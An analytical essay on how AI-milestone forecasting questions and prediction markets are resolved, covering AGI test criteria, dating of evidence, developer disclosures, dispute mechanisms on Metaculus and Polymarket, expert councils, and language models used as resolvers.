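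The criterion can still be met even though the contest has ended, because the system only has to pass a test "of the type" that would have won. But somebody has to organise such a test, and somebody else has to decide whether it is similar enough. Metaculus' administrators have interpreted the criterion as requiring an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. The result therefore shouldn't count if a university finds that volunteers mistook a chatbot for a person after five minutes of small talk, even though headlines would probably announce that AI had passed the Turing test.

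Aguirre's separate question on human-machine parity depends even more on an organiser. In its test, expert interviewers put two hours of exam questions to a machine and to three graduate students in physics, mathematics and computer science, and the machine must outscore at least two of them. Metaculus describes this as arguably a somewhat higher bar than the weakly general question. No existing competition works this way, so the interviewers, the students and an impartial marker would all have to be recruited for the purpose. The probability of a documented pass is

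P(pass) = P(someone runs the test) × P(the machine passes, if someone does)

If a machine has a 95% chance of passing a test, but there is only a 30% chance that anyone runs the test, the chance of a documented pass is about 29%. This is a clear case of what Parallel called a trivial pathway, because most of the uncertainty is about whether anyone will run the test.

If nobody has held a test, the committee for general AI could use expert judgement to decide that a system would pass it. Parallel also allowed expert judgement in its question on high-school mathematics.

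The SAT criterion has a different problem, which is that few developers publish enough about their training data to show that it contains fewer than ten SAT papers. Models are trained on huge collections of text from the web, where SAT papers are easy to find. A model could therefore fail to meet the criterion even if it had a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad. To satisfy a strict resolver, a developer would have to train a model specially, or at least filter its training data and let someone check it.

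Winograd schemas, by contrast, were easier than their designers intended. The designers wanted a test that a system couldn't pass by using statistics from large collections of text. But according to the computer scientist Anthony Cohn, in work published by the OECD, systems using such statistics did far better than anyone had anticipated, at least on the test set then in use. A pass still satisfies the criterion, but it is weaker evidence of understanding than people expected when the challenge was designed.

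### Which date the question takes

In an invented example, a lab releases a system called A, and four documents appear in 2027:

| Date | Document | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| January 11 | The lab's system card | Winograd schemas |
| March 2 | An outside preprint | SAT mathematics, including a check of the training data |
| May 20 | The lab's blog post, with uncut footage | *Montezuma's Revenge* |
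| September 8 | A university's report on a Turing test it held in June | Turing test |

Some forecasters dispute the Turing test, and on November 1 Aguirre and his two experts vote that A meets all four criteria. The weakly general question should resolve to September 8, because that is the first day the public had a description of the system and all the required capabilities. The November vote only confirms this. The test took place in June, but the question's wording overrides Metaculus' usual preference for the date of the event.

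Forecasters who had bet on an early date could argue for January 11. The system card had described A by then, A presumably already had all four abilities, and the wording allows someone to judge later that A met the criteria. The weakness is that the rule requires a description of the system *and its capabilities*, and the system card covers only one of the four abilities.

Changing one detail can change the answer date or leave the question open. If the lab had stated on June 14 that A could do everything on the list, and the experts found that statement credible, the answer would be June 14. If the footage from May showed a specially trained copy of A, the four documents would describe two systems and the question would stay open. Labs also update their models without renaming them, and the rules don't specify how much a system can change before it counts as a new one. A question writer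 could avoid most of these problems by requiring one dated version of the model to take all the tests within, say, three months.

### Relying on the developer's word

A developer's statement may well be the only evidence that ever covers the whole list of criteria. Outsiders can give a public model an SAT paper, but they can't easily inspect its training data, and few would spend 100 hours of game time on a single criterion.

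Metaculus' rule is easier for developers to meet than the AI Forecasting Dictionary's. A blog post with no outputs, demo or press coverage could count as a "confident credible statement" under Metaculus' rule, even though it isn't a credible technical announcement under the Dictionary's. How much support the statement needs depends on what the resolver thinks "credible" means. If a lab has published accurate results for years, its report of an SAT score might deserve trust, since people can check the score once the model is public. The same lab's report of a Turing test deserves less trust if it held the test in private with its own staff as judges.

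The statement must also address these criteria. Greg Brockman's remark about the "AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra doesn't qualify, because he didn't say that Astra could pass a Loebner-type test or explore 24 rooms of a 1984 Atari game. Companies have little commercial reason to announce such results, so the labs best placed to resolve the question may never do so. Outsiders or the expert panel would then have to assemble the evidence.

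### Systems the public hasn't seen

A lab can also have a system that meets every criterion and say nothing about it. Metaculus' questions depend on a public description, so their forecasts include both the time until the system exists and the further time until somebody discloses it. Suppose the median forecast for a lab having a weakly general system is March 2027, and labs usually take six months to describe a new system. The forecast for the question would then be about September 2027. If labs began to wait a year instead, it would move to March 2028 with no change in what AI could do.

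The best public evidence about unreleased systems in late 2026 comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI. Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the investigation took 11 weeks and covered three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 had finished training in July, so at least three months passed before the public learned about it.

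METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. The estimate includes unreleased models, and thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public ones could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. A forecasting question about the speed of Anthropic's progress could therefore resolve differently depending on whether it counts unreleased models.

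Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was still allowed to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would show other companies how to go faster.

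The report doesn't resolve either Metaculus question, but it could make the resolution date harder to determine. If Anthropic later proves that Model 4 could have passed all four tests for weakly general AI in October, a forecaster might argue for November 5, the day METR described Model 4 to the public. But an overall benchmark trend and a poll in which staff called themselves about 12 times as productive don't describe the four abilities, so the later announcement should set the date.

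### A threshold that Anthropic expected to meet

Five days after METR's report, Anthropic disclosed an apparent milestone that depends on a forecast. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which under American law requires a registration document called an S-1. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared successive versions of this document. In the November 2 amendment, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. In the November 10 amendment, it wrote that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

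The policy applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, meaning two years' worth of earlier progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. Including expectations can be sensible, because a company may want to prepare for a danger before measuring it, and benchmark results arrive only after the research behind them. But Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when it expects it.

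A forecasting question that asked only whether Anthropic had met its threshold would have had two seemingly contradictory answers within a week. In the system card for the newly released Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic stated that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. In the filing the next day, Anthropic stated that the company had met it. Both statements can be correct, because the system card covers a single model and the filing covers the company's expected progress.

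METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. METR's later interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so a resolver could justify answering Ambiguous to a question about whether progress had actually doubled. A question about whether Anthropic would *say* it had met the threshold resolves to Yes, on November 10.

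### Where the Dictionary puts these documents

METR's assessment is probably a credible technical announcement, under the provision for second-hand reports from trusted technical sources. Even with the redactions, it gives an estimate with a margin of error and explains what METR had access to, which is more detail than many acceptable blog posts give. It qualifies for the claim that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, but a claim that Model 4 can do a particular task would need similar detail about that task. The assessment can't be a credible media report, because METR isn't a news outlet. The articles in ETV Bharat and The Indian Express don't qualify as credible media reports either, because both relay the finding and attribute it to METR.

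The provision handles redaction badly, though, because it measures how much a report discloses rather than how much its writer checked. METR spent weeks checking and then had to leave out much of what it saw. With heavier redactions, the report might have failed the Dictionary's test, even though METR's work would have been just as thorough.

Anthropic's filing satisfies neither definition, because it isn't a blog post, preprint or journal paper, and a company's account of itself isn't second-hand. It also couldn't include sample outputs, since nobody can run a future model. Metaculus' evidence clause would exclude such a statement too, because it requires developers to be talking about an "existing system".

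The filing has one advantage over a blog post, since a company can face legal claims if it misleads investors in such a document. This is a good reason to believe that Anthropic made the determination, but a much weaker reason to believe the forecast behind it, because an honest forecast can be wrong.

### Are detailed criteria worth the trouble?

Forecasts that avoid a list of odd tests often don't define AGI at all. The *State of AI Report* published in October 2026 ended its predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027", and Lee asks how anyone will be able to grade that. If Nathan Benaich, the investor who wrote the report, says in a year that the prediction came true, critics can reply that the system isn't AGI, and neither side will have a definition to cite. Metaculus' forecasters at least know what would count as AGI, so they can forecast its arrival without first arguing over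 what the term means.

Readers see the words "general AI" and a date, but seldom the tests behind them, such as assembling a model Ferrari. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* explains that even people who define AGI as matching humans at most tasks can dispute which tasks count and which humans set the standard. Any list of four tests settles both questions somewhat arbitrarily, and its choices become outdated. In 2020, a single system that could pass the four weaker tests would have seemed extraordinary. By 2026, someone could be unimpressed by a model that passed them all, or amazed by one that failed because it had never encountered the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

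In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the system which resolves the harder question won't be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. The figure is weak evidence, because the market had attracted very little money and depends on one person's opinion. But the worry that the question is too weak is reasonable, since a model that can't acquire new abilities for itself might still pass all four tests.

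The forecast date for general AI can vary greatly with the definition. LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, defined AGI as a system that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the human cost. Lee reports that the panel's median forecast in April and May 2026 was 2050. Metaculus' median for general AI was 2030 at roughly the same time, even though its criteria include a robotics test and LEAP's exclude physical work. The forecasters also differ, so the definitions may not explain the whole 20-year gap. Even so, a journalist who reported both figures as forecasts of "AGI" would be comparing answers to different questions.

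Removing the criteria would only delay the argument over what AGI means until somebody had to score the forecasts. It would be better to keep the criteria and change the questions' titles. "When will one AI system pass these four tests?" is a dull title, but nobody would think it was about machines that can do every job. Question writers should also specify what replaces a test that has closed down.

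A mistake about when general AI arrived may also affect other forecasts. Metaculus has questions about the world "five years after AGI", including its economic growth and whether humans will be extinct. Another is about how many months will separate the first weakly general AI from the first superintelligent one, and its median forecast in mid-2026 was 28.1. If that count starts from the date used for the question on weakly general AI, choosing January 11 over September 8 for system A would add almost eight months to the answer.

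## Who decides when evidence is disputed, late or withdrawn

If a resolver chose January 11 as the date for system A, a forecaster who had predicted September would have good reason to complain. Who hears the complaint depends on the platform.

| Platform | Who decides | Who could profit from a wrong answer | What the losing side can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Staff administrators, or a named council for a few questions | Forecasters competing for rankings and prizes | Ask the administrators to look again |
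| Manifold | The market's creator | Traders, including a creator who has bet | Ask the moderators to step in |
| Kalshi | The company | Traders on the side that gets paid | Complain to the company or its regulator |
| Polymarket | Whoever proposes an answer, then token holders if traders dispute it twice | Traders, including token holders who vote | Post a bond and dispute the proposal in time |

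### Administrators, creators and exchanges

Metaculus moderators review proposed questions, but under the site's *Question Approval Checklist* they have no authority to resolve them. The checklist also tells question writers to avoid resolution criteria that depend on a poll of users in the comments. Otherwise, people who had already forecast on a question could vote on its answer.

Metaculus administrators can misread the criteria or miss a document. Metaculus doesn't sell shares, so they have none to protect, though they presumably want the site's published track record to look good. A forecaster who disagrees with them can tag them in a comment, and the same team then reconsiders. Metaculus asks for stronger evidence if the complaint is about unclear criteria and nobody raised it while the question was open, so a complaint that "unified system" is vague needs less evidence if someone makes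 it before the question closes.

For questions that could be among the top 1% in impact, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council of one or more people named in the criteria. To make an Ambiguous outcome less likely, the council chooses the answer that best fits the question, on its own authority. Metaculus may replace an unavailable member, which is useful for an AI question that could stay open for decades.

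On Manifold, a market's creator decides how it resolves. The creator knows best what the question was supposed to mean, but can also trade in the market and so may own shares in the outcome. Moderators are the only check, and they intervene only in exceptional cases. In the market on the Christiano–Yudkowsky forecasts, Christiano and Yudkowsky were to decide the outcome instead of the creator.

Kalshi settles disputes itself, as most prediction-market companies do, according to Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026. If Kalshi drafted a rule badly, the people judging the dispute work for the company that made the mistake. However, traders know who decided, and a federal regulator supervises the company.

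### From a $750 bond to a token vote

Polymarket resolves most of its markets through UMA, a separate crypto project, in up to four steps:

1. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the market resolves, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. A dispute opens a second round with a new proposal, which anyone can dispute in turn.
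4. A second dispute sends the question to people who hold UMA's tokens. They debate it on the chat service Discord for a day or two and then vote for about 48 hours.

A disputed market takes four to six days in all. A wrong or premature proposal costs the proposer the whole bond, but $750 is a small deterrent for someone with a lot of money in the market. Suppose a wrong answer would pay a trader $100,000. Proposing it breaks even if the chance that nobody objects is only

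750 / (100,000 + 750) ≈ 0.7%

A bad proposal is unlikely to go undisputed in a big market, because traders on the other side are watching. The risk is greater in small markets. Total trading in Polymarket's 2026 Olympiad market was about $10,000, so few of its traders can have had as much at stake as the $750 bond needed to dispute a proposal. For the others, disputing a bad proposal could have put more money at risk than accepting it.

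In UMA's final vote, each person's vote counts in proportion to the tokens they hold. UMA fines voters who end up in the minority, which pushes them towards the answer they expect other voters to give, although the fine is meant to push them towards the correct one. Someone who is sure the answer is Yes, but expects most tokens to go to No, saves money by voting No.

The Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had bet on the outcome in more than 300 disputes over the previous year, or nearly one in five. The ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes in most disputes. The foundation that oversees UMA replied that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost. Polymarket pointed out that only 0.2% of its contracts reach a vote.

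A voter known as Scout, who admitted betting on disputes while voting on them, argued that people with nothing at stake spend "five minutes max" on research, and that the realistic alternative to voters like him was "morons with no conflict of interest". He is probably right that money makes people look harder, but a voter who already owns Yes shares has a financial incentive to look for arguments for Yes.

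Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. In March 2025, a large token holder helped settle it as Yes, although the two countries had reached no agreement. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that Polymarket acknowledged the result had gone against its users' expectations, but gave no refunds. Polymarket has occasionally overruled a vote, but traders can't count on it to do so. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that the whole process is open to manipulation.

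The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) gave November 2 as the tentative date for Polymarket to move new markets to software that can take answers from UMA, the data provider Chainlink and other sources. The security firm OpenZeppelin reviewed UMA's part of the upgrade in its *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026). The new version lets UMA restrict who may propose an answer and requires an approved resolver to finalise the result. That should stop some frivolous proposals, but traders then have to trust the people who decide who is approved. The code doesn't limit how long a market can stay unresolved if the answer keeps coming back as "too early".

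### A Bitcoin sale disclosed a day late

About 69% of the 558 disputed Polymarket events that Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) collected for *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* concerned sport, politics or cryptocurrency. One of the best-documented votes was about Bitcoin, but its outcome depended on a problem that also arises in AI questions.

Between May 26 and May 31, 2026, the company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, sold 32 of its more than 800,000 bitcoins for about $2.5 million. Polymarket had a market on whether the company would sell any by May 31, but Strategy disclosed the sale in a regulatory filing on June 1. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026), users proposed No twice, other users disputed it both times, and UMA token holders had to choose between No, Yes and "Too Early".

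Nobody denied that the sale had happened in time. Polymarket argued, in a note on the market's page, that no company statement, blockchain data or consensus of credible reporting had confirmed it before the deadline. Frances (2026), in *Polymarket Is Refusing to Pay Out on an $80 Million Bitcoin Bet*, reports that the note appeared only after the conflict had begun. Traders complained that most of the $80 million had already been traded by then. Yes shares fell below one cent while the vote was still open, so traders plainly expected the voters to follow Polymarket.

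The case for Yes seems stronger. The market's title was about whether the company would sell, and a filing with the securities regulator is about the strongest evidence of a sale there is. Polymarket's reading turned a question about an event into one about the date of its announcement. A grace period would allow for late evidence while still giving the market an end date. PolymarketGuide's *All Precedents*, an unofficial archive of past decisions, includes an earthquake market that required the earthquake to occur by the end of July but allowed another week for it to appear on the official list.

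A similar gap between a result and its announcement is normal in AI. Levent Alpöge had the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 15 and announced it on November 20. A market on whether a proof would exist by November 17 would have led to the same argument, with no grace period to settle it.

Late clarifications also mean that bettors and voters work from different rules. *Polymarket Isn't a Prediction Market for the Real World* makes this point about a market on whether a suicide note by Jeffrey Epstein would be released by May 8, 2026. Votes were overwhelmingly for Yes when Polymarket issued an update about the articles cited as proof. Under Polymarket's policy, a clarification can't change a question's fundamental intent, but Polymarket decides what that intent was. Metaculus is more cautious, and its administrators mostly clarify a question when it is new, when its criteria conflict,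 or when the change adds detail without altering the meaning much. If a clarification would be unfair to people who have already forecast, they often leave the question unscored.

### Why Metaculus leaves some questions unscored

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. Forecasters agree to be scored on a text, and if two careful readers reasonably interpret it differently, one will get a bad score through no fault of their own. The community forecast also suffers, because it averages answers to two different questions. Metaculus therefore follows the written criteria wherever it can, and doesn't score the question when they don't lead to an answer.

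Metaculus can resolve a question as Ambiguous because reports conflict or because the available material doesn't show what happened. It can annul a question because of defects such as an outcome that the criteria didn't cover or an unstated assumption that turned out to be false, for example that a data source would keep its methods. Metaculus introduced annulment in April 2023, and before then it called both kinds of resolution Ambiguous.

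In *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI*, Anthony (2018) asked about a contest in resolving ambiguous pronouns. The community forecast, from 77 people, was 88.7. The question resolved as Ambiguous on the last day of 2020, most likely because nobody held the contest. Today Metaculus would probably annul such a question rather than call it ambiguous, since the facts would be clear. Either way, a forecaster who had suspected that there would be no contest couldn't earn any points for it.

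### Questions with no path to No

Metaculus accepts questions with a high burden of proof, even though they lean towards No, as long as the criteria provide a clear way to reach both Yes and No. It objects to questions whose only realistic outcomes are Yes or annulment.

A leaked document could prove a Yes to the question "Did any company have a system in 2026 that could pass all four tests for weakly general AI?", but nobody can inspect every company's computers to prove a No. If Metaculus annuls the question when no leak appears, forecasters are scored only when the answer is Yes. Even if the chance of a leak is just 10%, a forecaster who enters 99% earns 99 points when one appears, while a forecaster who enters 10% loses 232. Everybody therefore does best by entering 99%, and readers learn nothing from the forecast.

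Forecasting questions usually handle missing evidence by setting a deadline, after which they resolve to No. Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Mythos* gives the rules for a Polymarket market on the first coding score that Anthropic's Claude Mythos receives on a public leaderboard. If the score is unavailable when the market is due to settle, traders wait until the end of the seventh day after the model first appears on the leaderboard. If there is still no score, the market resolves to No. This rule gives forecasters a reason to enter low probabilities when they expect no evidence. The drawback is that a No may mean only that the evidence never became available, which is common for AI milestones because the developer often holds it.

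### The AI Forecasting Resolution Council of 2019

Sometimes the proof doesn't exist because nobody has done the experiment. Parallel gave the example of a forecaster in 2000 who predicts that by 2020 an AI will play the board game Othello better than any human after learning only by playing against itself. The method behind AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go this way, could very plausibly have done it. But nobody had built a powerful Othello program of that kind, so the forecast counted as wrong, even though the forecaster had misjudged people's interest in Othello rather than the technology.

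Parallel created the AI Forecasting Resolution Council in 2019 to handle such cases. Its members, researchers who knew the technical side of AI, would judge whether a competent team could have built the system with the technology of the day. They would also compare results on different benchmarks and settle what terms such as "hard-coded domain knowledge" covered. Parallel planned for at least five members from a range of organisations, who would meet about once a quarter and decide yes-or-no questions by majority vote. Any forecasting project could ask for a verdict. The members didn't have to give reasons, which saved them time but would have made it hard for later forecasters to learn from their decisions.

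Parallel's question on high-school mathematics, which had a 2021 deadline, could resolve Yes in three ways, two of which relied on such a council. The first was a credible report of a 70% score. The second was the experts' judgement that a competent lab could build such a model, with 95% likelihood. The third was a result on another benchmark that the experts judged equally impressive, with 95% confidence, so forecasters didn't have to predict which benchmark would be popular with researchers in two years.

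The 95% threshold is a high burden of proof, however. Suppose the council considers ten such questions and is 80% confident each time that a lab could build the system. If its confidence is well calibrated, labs could build about eight of the ten, yet all ten fall short of 95%, and they resolve to No unless another route to Yes rescues them. With a 50% threshold all ten would resolve to Yes, and about two would be wrong. A threshold of 95% minimises the expected harm only if a mistaken Yes is

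0.95 / 0.05 = 19

times as bad as a mistaken No. That may suit a question that triggers some drastic policy. For a question that is meant to measure progress, a mistaken No misleads readers about as much as a mistaken Yes, and something nearer 50% would have been better.

The AI Forecasting Resolution Council seems to have become inactive. Its request form was still online in November 2025, with a promise to reply within a week on whether the council could take a request, but published verdicts are hard to find. If the council had already stopped meeting by the mathematics question's deadline, two of the three ways the question could resolve Yes would have had no judges. A question that relies on a panel needs a rule for replacing that panel, as Metaculus has for its own councils.

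### Predicting the judges

One objection to expert panels is that forecasters end up predicting the experts' decisions. If one member is a well-known sceptic about neural networks, a good forecaster studies that person's opinions as well as the technology, and the forecast then partly reflects the panel's attitudes.

Parallel replied that the evaluators should be people whose opinions are harder to forecast than the underlying event. If studying the technology is the easiest way to predict the verdict, forecasters will do that. Parallel also suggested drawing the voters for each verdict at random from a larger pool, which would make studying any one of them less worthwhile.

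The size of the problem depends on how reliable the panel is. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, and the judges reach the right verdict with probability r whichever way the truth lies, then

P(verdict is Yes) = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)

Suppose p is 90%. With a single judge who is right 80% of the time, the best forecast of the verdict is 74%. With five such judges who err independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time and the best forecast is 85%, which is close enough to 90% for most purposes. Real experts read the same papers and talk to one another, so their errors overlap and using five of them improves accuracy by less than this. That is a good reason to choose members from different organisations.

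Every way of resolving a question involves some judgement. If there is no panel, an administrator, the question's creator or a crowd of token holders decides, and forecasters have to allow for their habits too. On a technical question, experts who have no bets and aren't fined for disagreeing with one another are surely easier to trust than UMA's voters. But a panel of experts isn't worth the trouble when a newspaper report can settle the question.

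### Evidence that comes late or disappears

Suppose Metaculus resolved the question about the robot's dinner to No in January 2028, and the uncut footage came out in February, showing that the robot had cooked the meal before the deadline. Metaculus can re-resolve a question if it finds that the answer was wrong "given the information available at the time". The footage wasn't available in January, so on a strict reading the original resolution was not an error. The administrators could still change it. A question writer who wants to be sure that such evidence will count can put re-resolution in the criteria, as in some election questions, in case the final count contradicts the first call.

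A withdrawn claim can fit the policy better. If an administrator had accepted Kevin Weil's post about the ten Erdős problems and answered Yes that Friday, the answer would have been wrong on the evidence of the day, because the old papers with the solutions were already available. Metaculus could have corrected it once people pointed to the papers.

Polymarket's timing rules work differently. PolymarketGuide advises that a proposal must rest on evidence available when someone makes it, so other traders can successfully dispute a premature proposal even if the claim later proves true. According to the archive of precedents, a proposal that had enough valid support at the time can stand even if contradictory information emerges later, but if nobody has proposed an answer by then, voters have to consider the new information too.

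In a hypothetical market that accepted an OpenAI executive's public statement as proof that an AI had solved an open Erdős problem, a trader could have proposed Yes on Friday evening, and the winners could have redeemed their shares after two hours without a dispute. If nobody had proposed an answer until Monday, the market might have gone to No. This rule gives traders certainty, but it can make the answer depend on how fast somebody posts a bond. Requiring traders to wait a few days before proposing Yes would have avoided this problem in this case.

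When news arrives late, someone must also decide when forecasting should have stopped. Metaculus can backdate a question's effective closing time to before the answer became clear, but forecasters then keep only the points they had accumulated by that time. Many would prefer a *retroactive closure*, which moves the closing date itself so that the shorter period counts as the whole question and they lose no points.

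This would distort forecasts of whether something will happen by a deadline. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the robot will cook the meal this year, and that if it does, it will do so at midyear. With a retroactive closure, the first six months make up the entire score if the answer is Yes, but only half of it if the answer is No. Yes therefore counts double, and the forecast that earns the most points in those months is

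(0.5 × 2) / (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 67%

although the forecaster believes 50%. Metaculus allows a retroactive closure only if nobody knows in advance when the event will occur and the timing has no effect on the outcome. A question about which model will win a contest on an unannounced date could qualify. If a question's own text calls for an inappropriate retroactive closure, Metaculus ignores that part.

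### AI models as resolvers

Language models can now do much of this work. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to produce a large supply of questions for testing AI forecasters. The system wrote 1,499 questions in the autumn of 2025 and resolved them the following January. Three AI agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer, one using a different prompt from the other two. When they disagreed, as they did on 131 questions, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 acted as a tiebreaker.

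The system answered Yes to 436 questions and No to 1,058, and it annulled 5. A human expert then resolved a random sample of 100 with care and found four errors. Two were wrong answers, and two were questions that the system should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues started from a uniform prior, which in effect adds one error and one correct answer to the sample, so their estimates are

error rate: (4 + 1) / (100 + 2) ≈ 4.9%

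questions that need annulling: (3 + 1) / (100 + 2) ≈ 3.9%

The second figure compares with about 8% of questions on Metaculus, but its 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the sample is too small to rule out equal rates. The comparison also favours the machine because its questions all had to resolve within about three months. It had also discarded nearly 90% of its drafts, keeping only those that other agents rated as very certain to be resolvable. Hardly any of its questions were about technology. A question about general AI that stays open for 15 years has many more chances to go wrong.

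An accuracy of about 95% is still impressive for a process that needs no staff time, since the human expert averaged 13 minutes per question. The agents' main weakness was that they annulled questions too rarely. Of the three questions in the sample that should have been annulled, the system annulled one, and without the tiebreaker it would have annulled none of the 1,499. The Gemini agents tended to rely on snippets in search results without checking whether the criteria allowed that source.

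Disputed questions are harder. Wen and colleagues gave five models 259 disputed Polymarket markets that had since been resolved, and told them to use only information from before UMA's decision. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the final outcome in 89.6% of cases, and the weakest model, a search version of GPT-4o, in 71.4%. These figures measure agreement with the outcome, not accuracy, so a model that correctly rejected a bad decision would score lower. The study also doesn't report the score for always answering No, which could be quite high if most disputes end that way.

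The same study found that models couldn't tell from a market's rules whether it would be disputed. On a test set in which half the markets had been disputed, the best model was right 57% of the time. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from messy events and conflicting reports, and that clear wording isn't decisive. But the models may simply have been bad at spotting gaps in the rules. The rules of the Strategy market could have looked clear until the company filed its report a day late.
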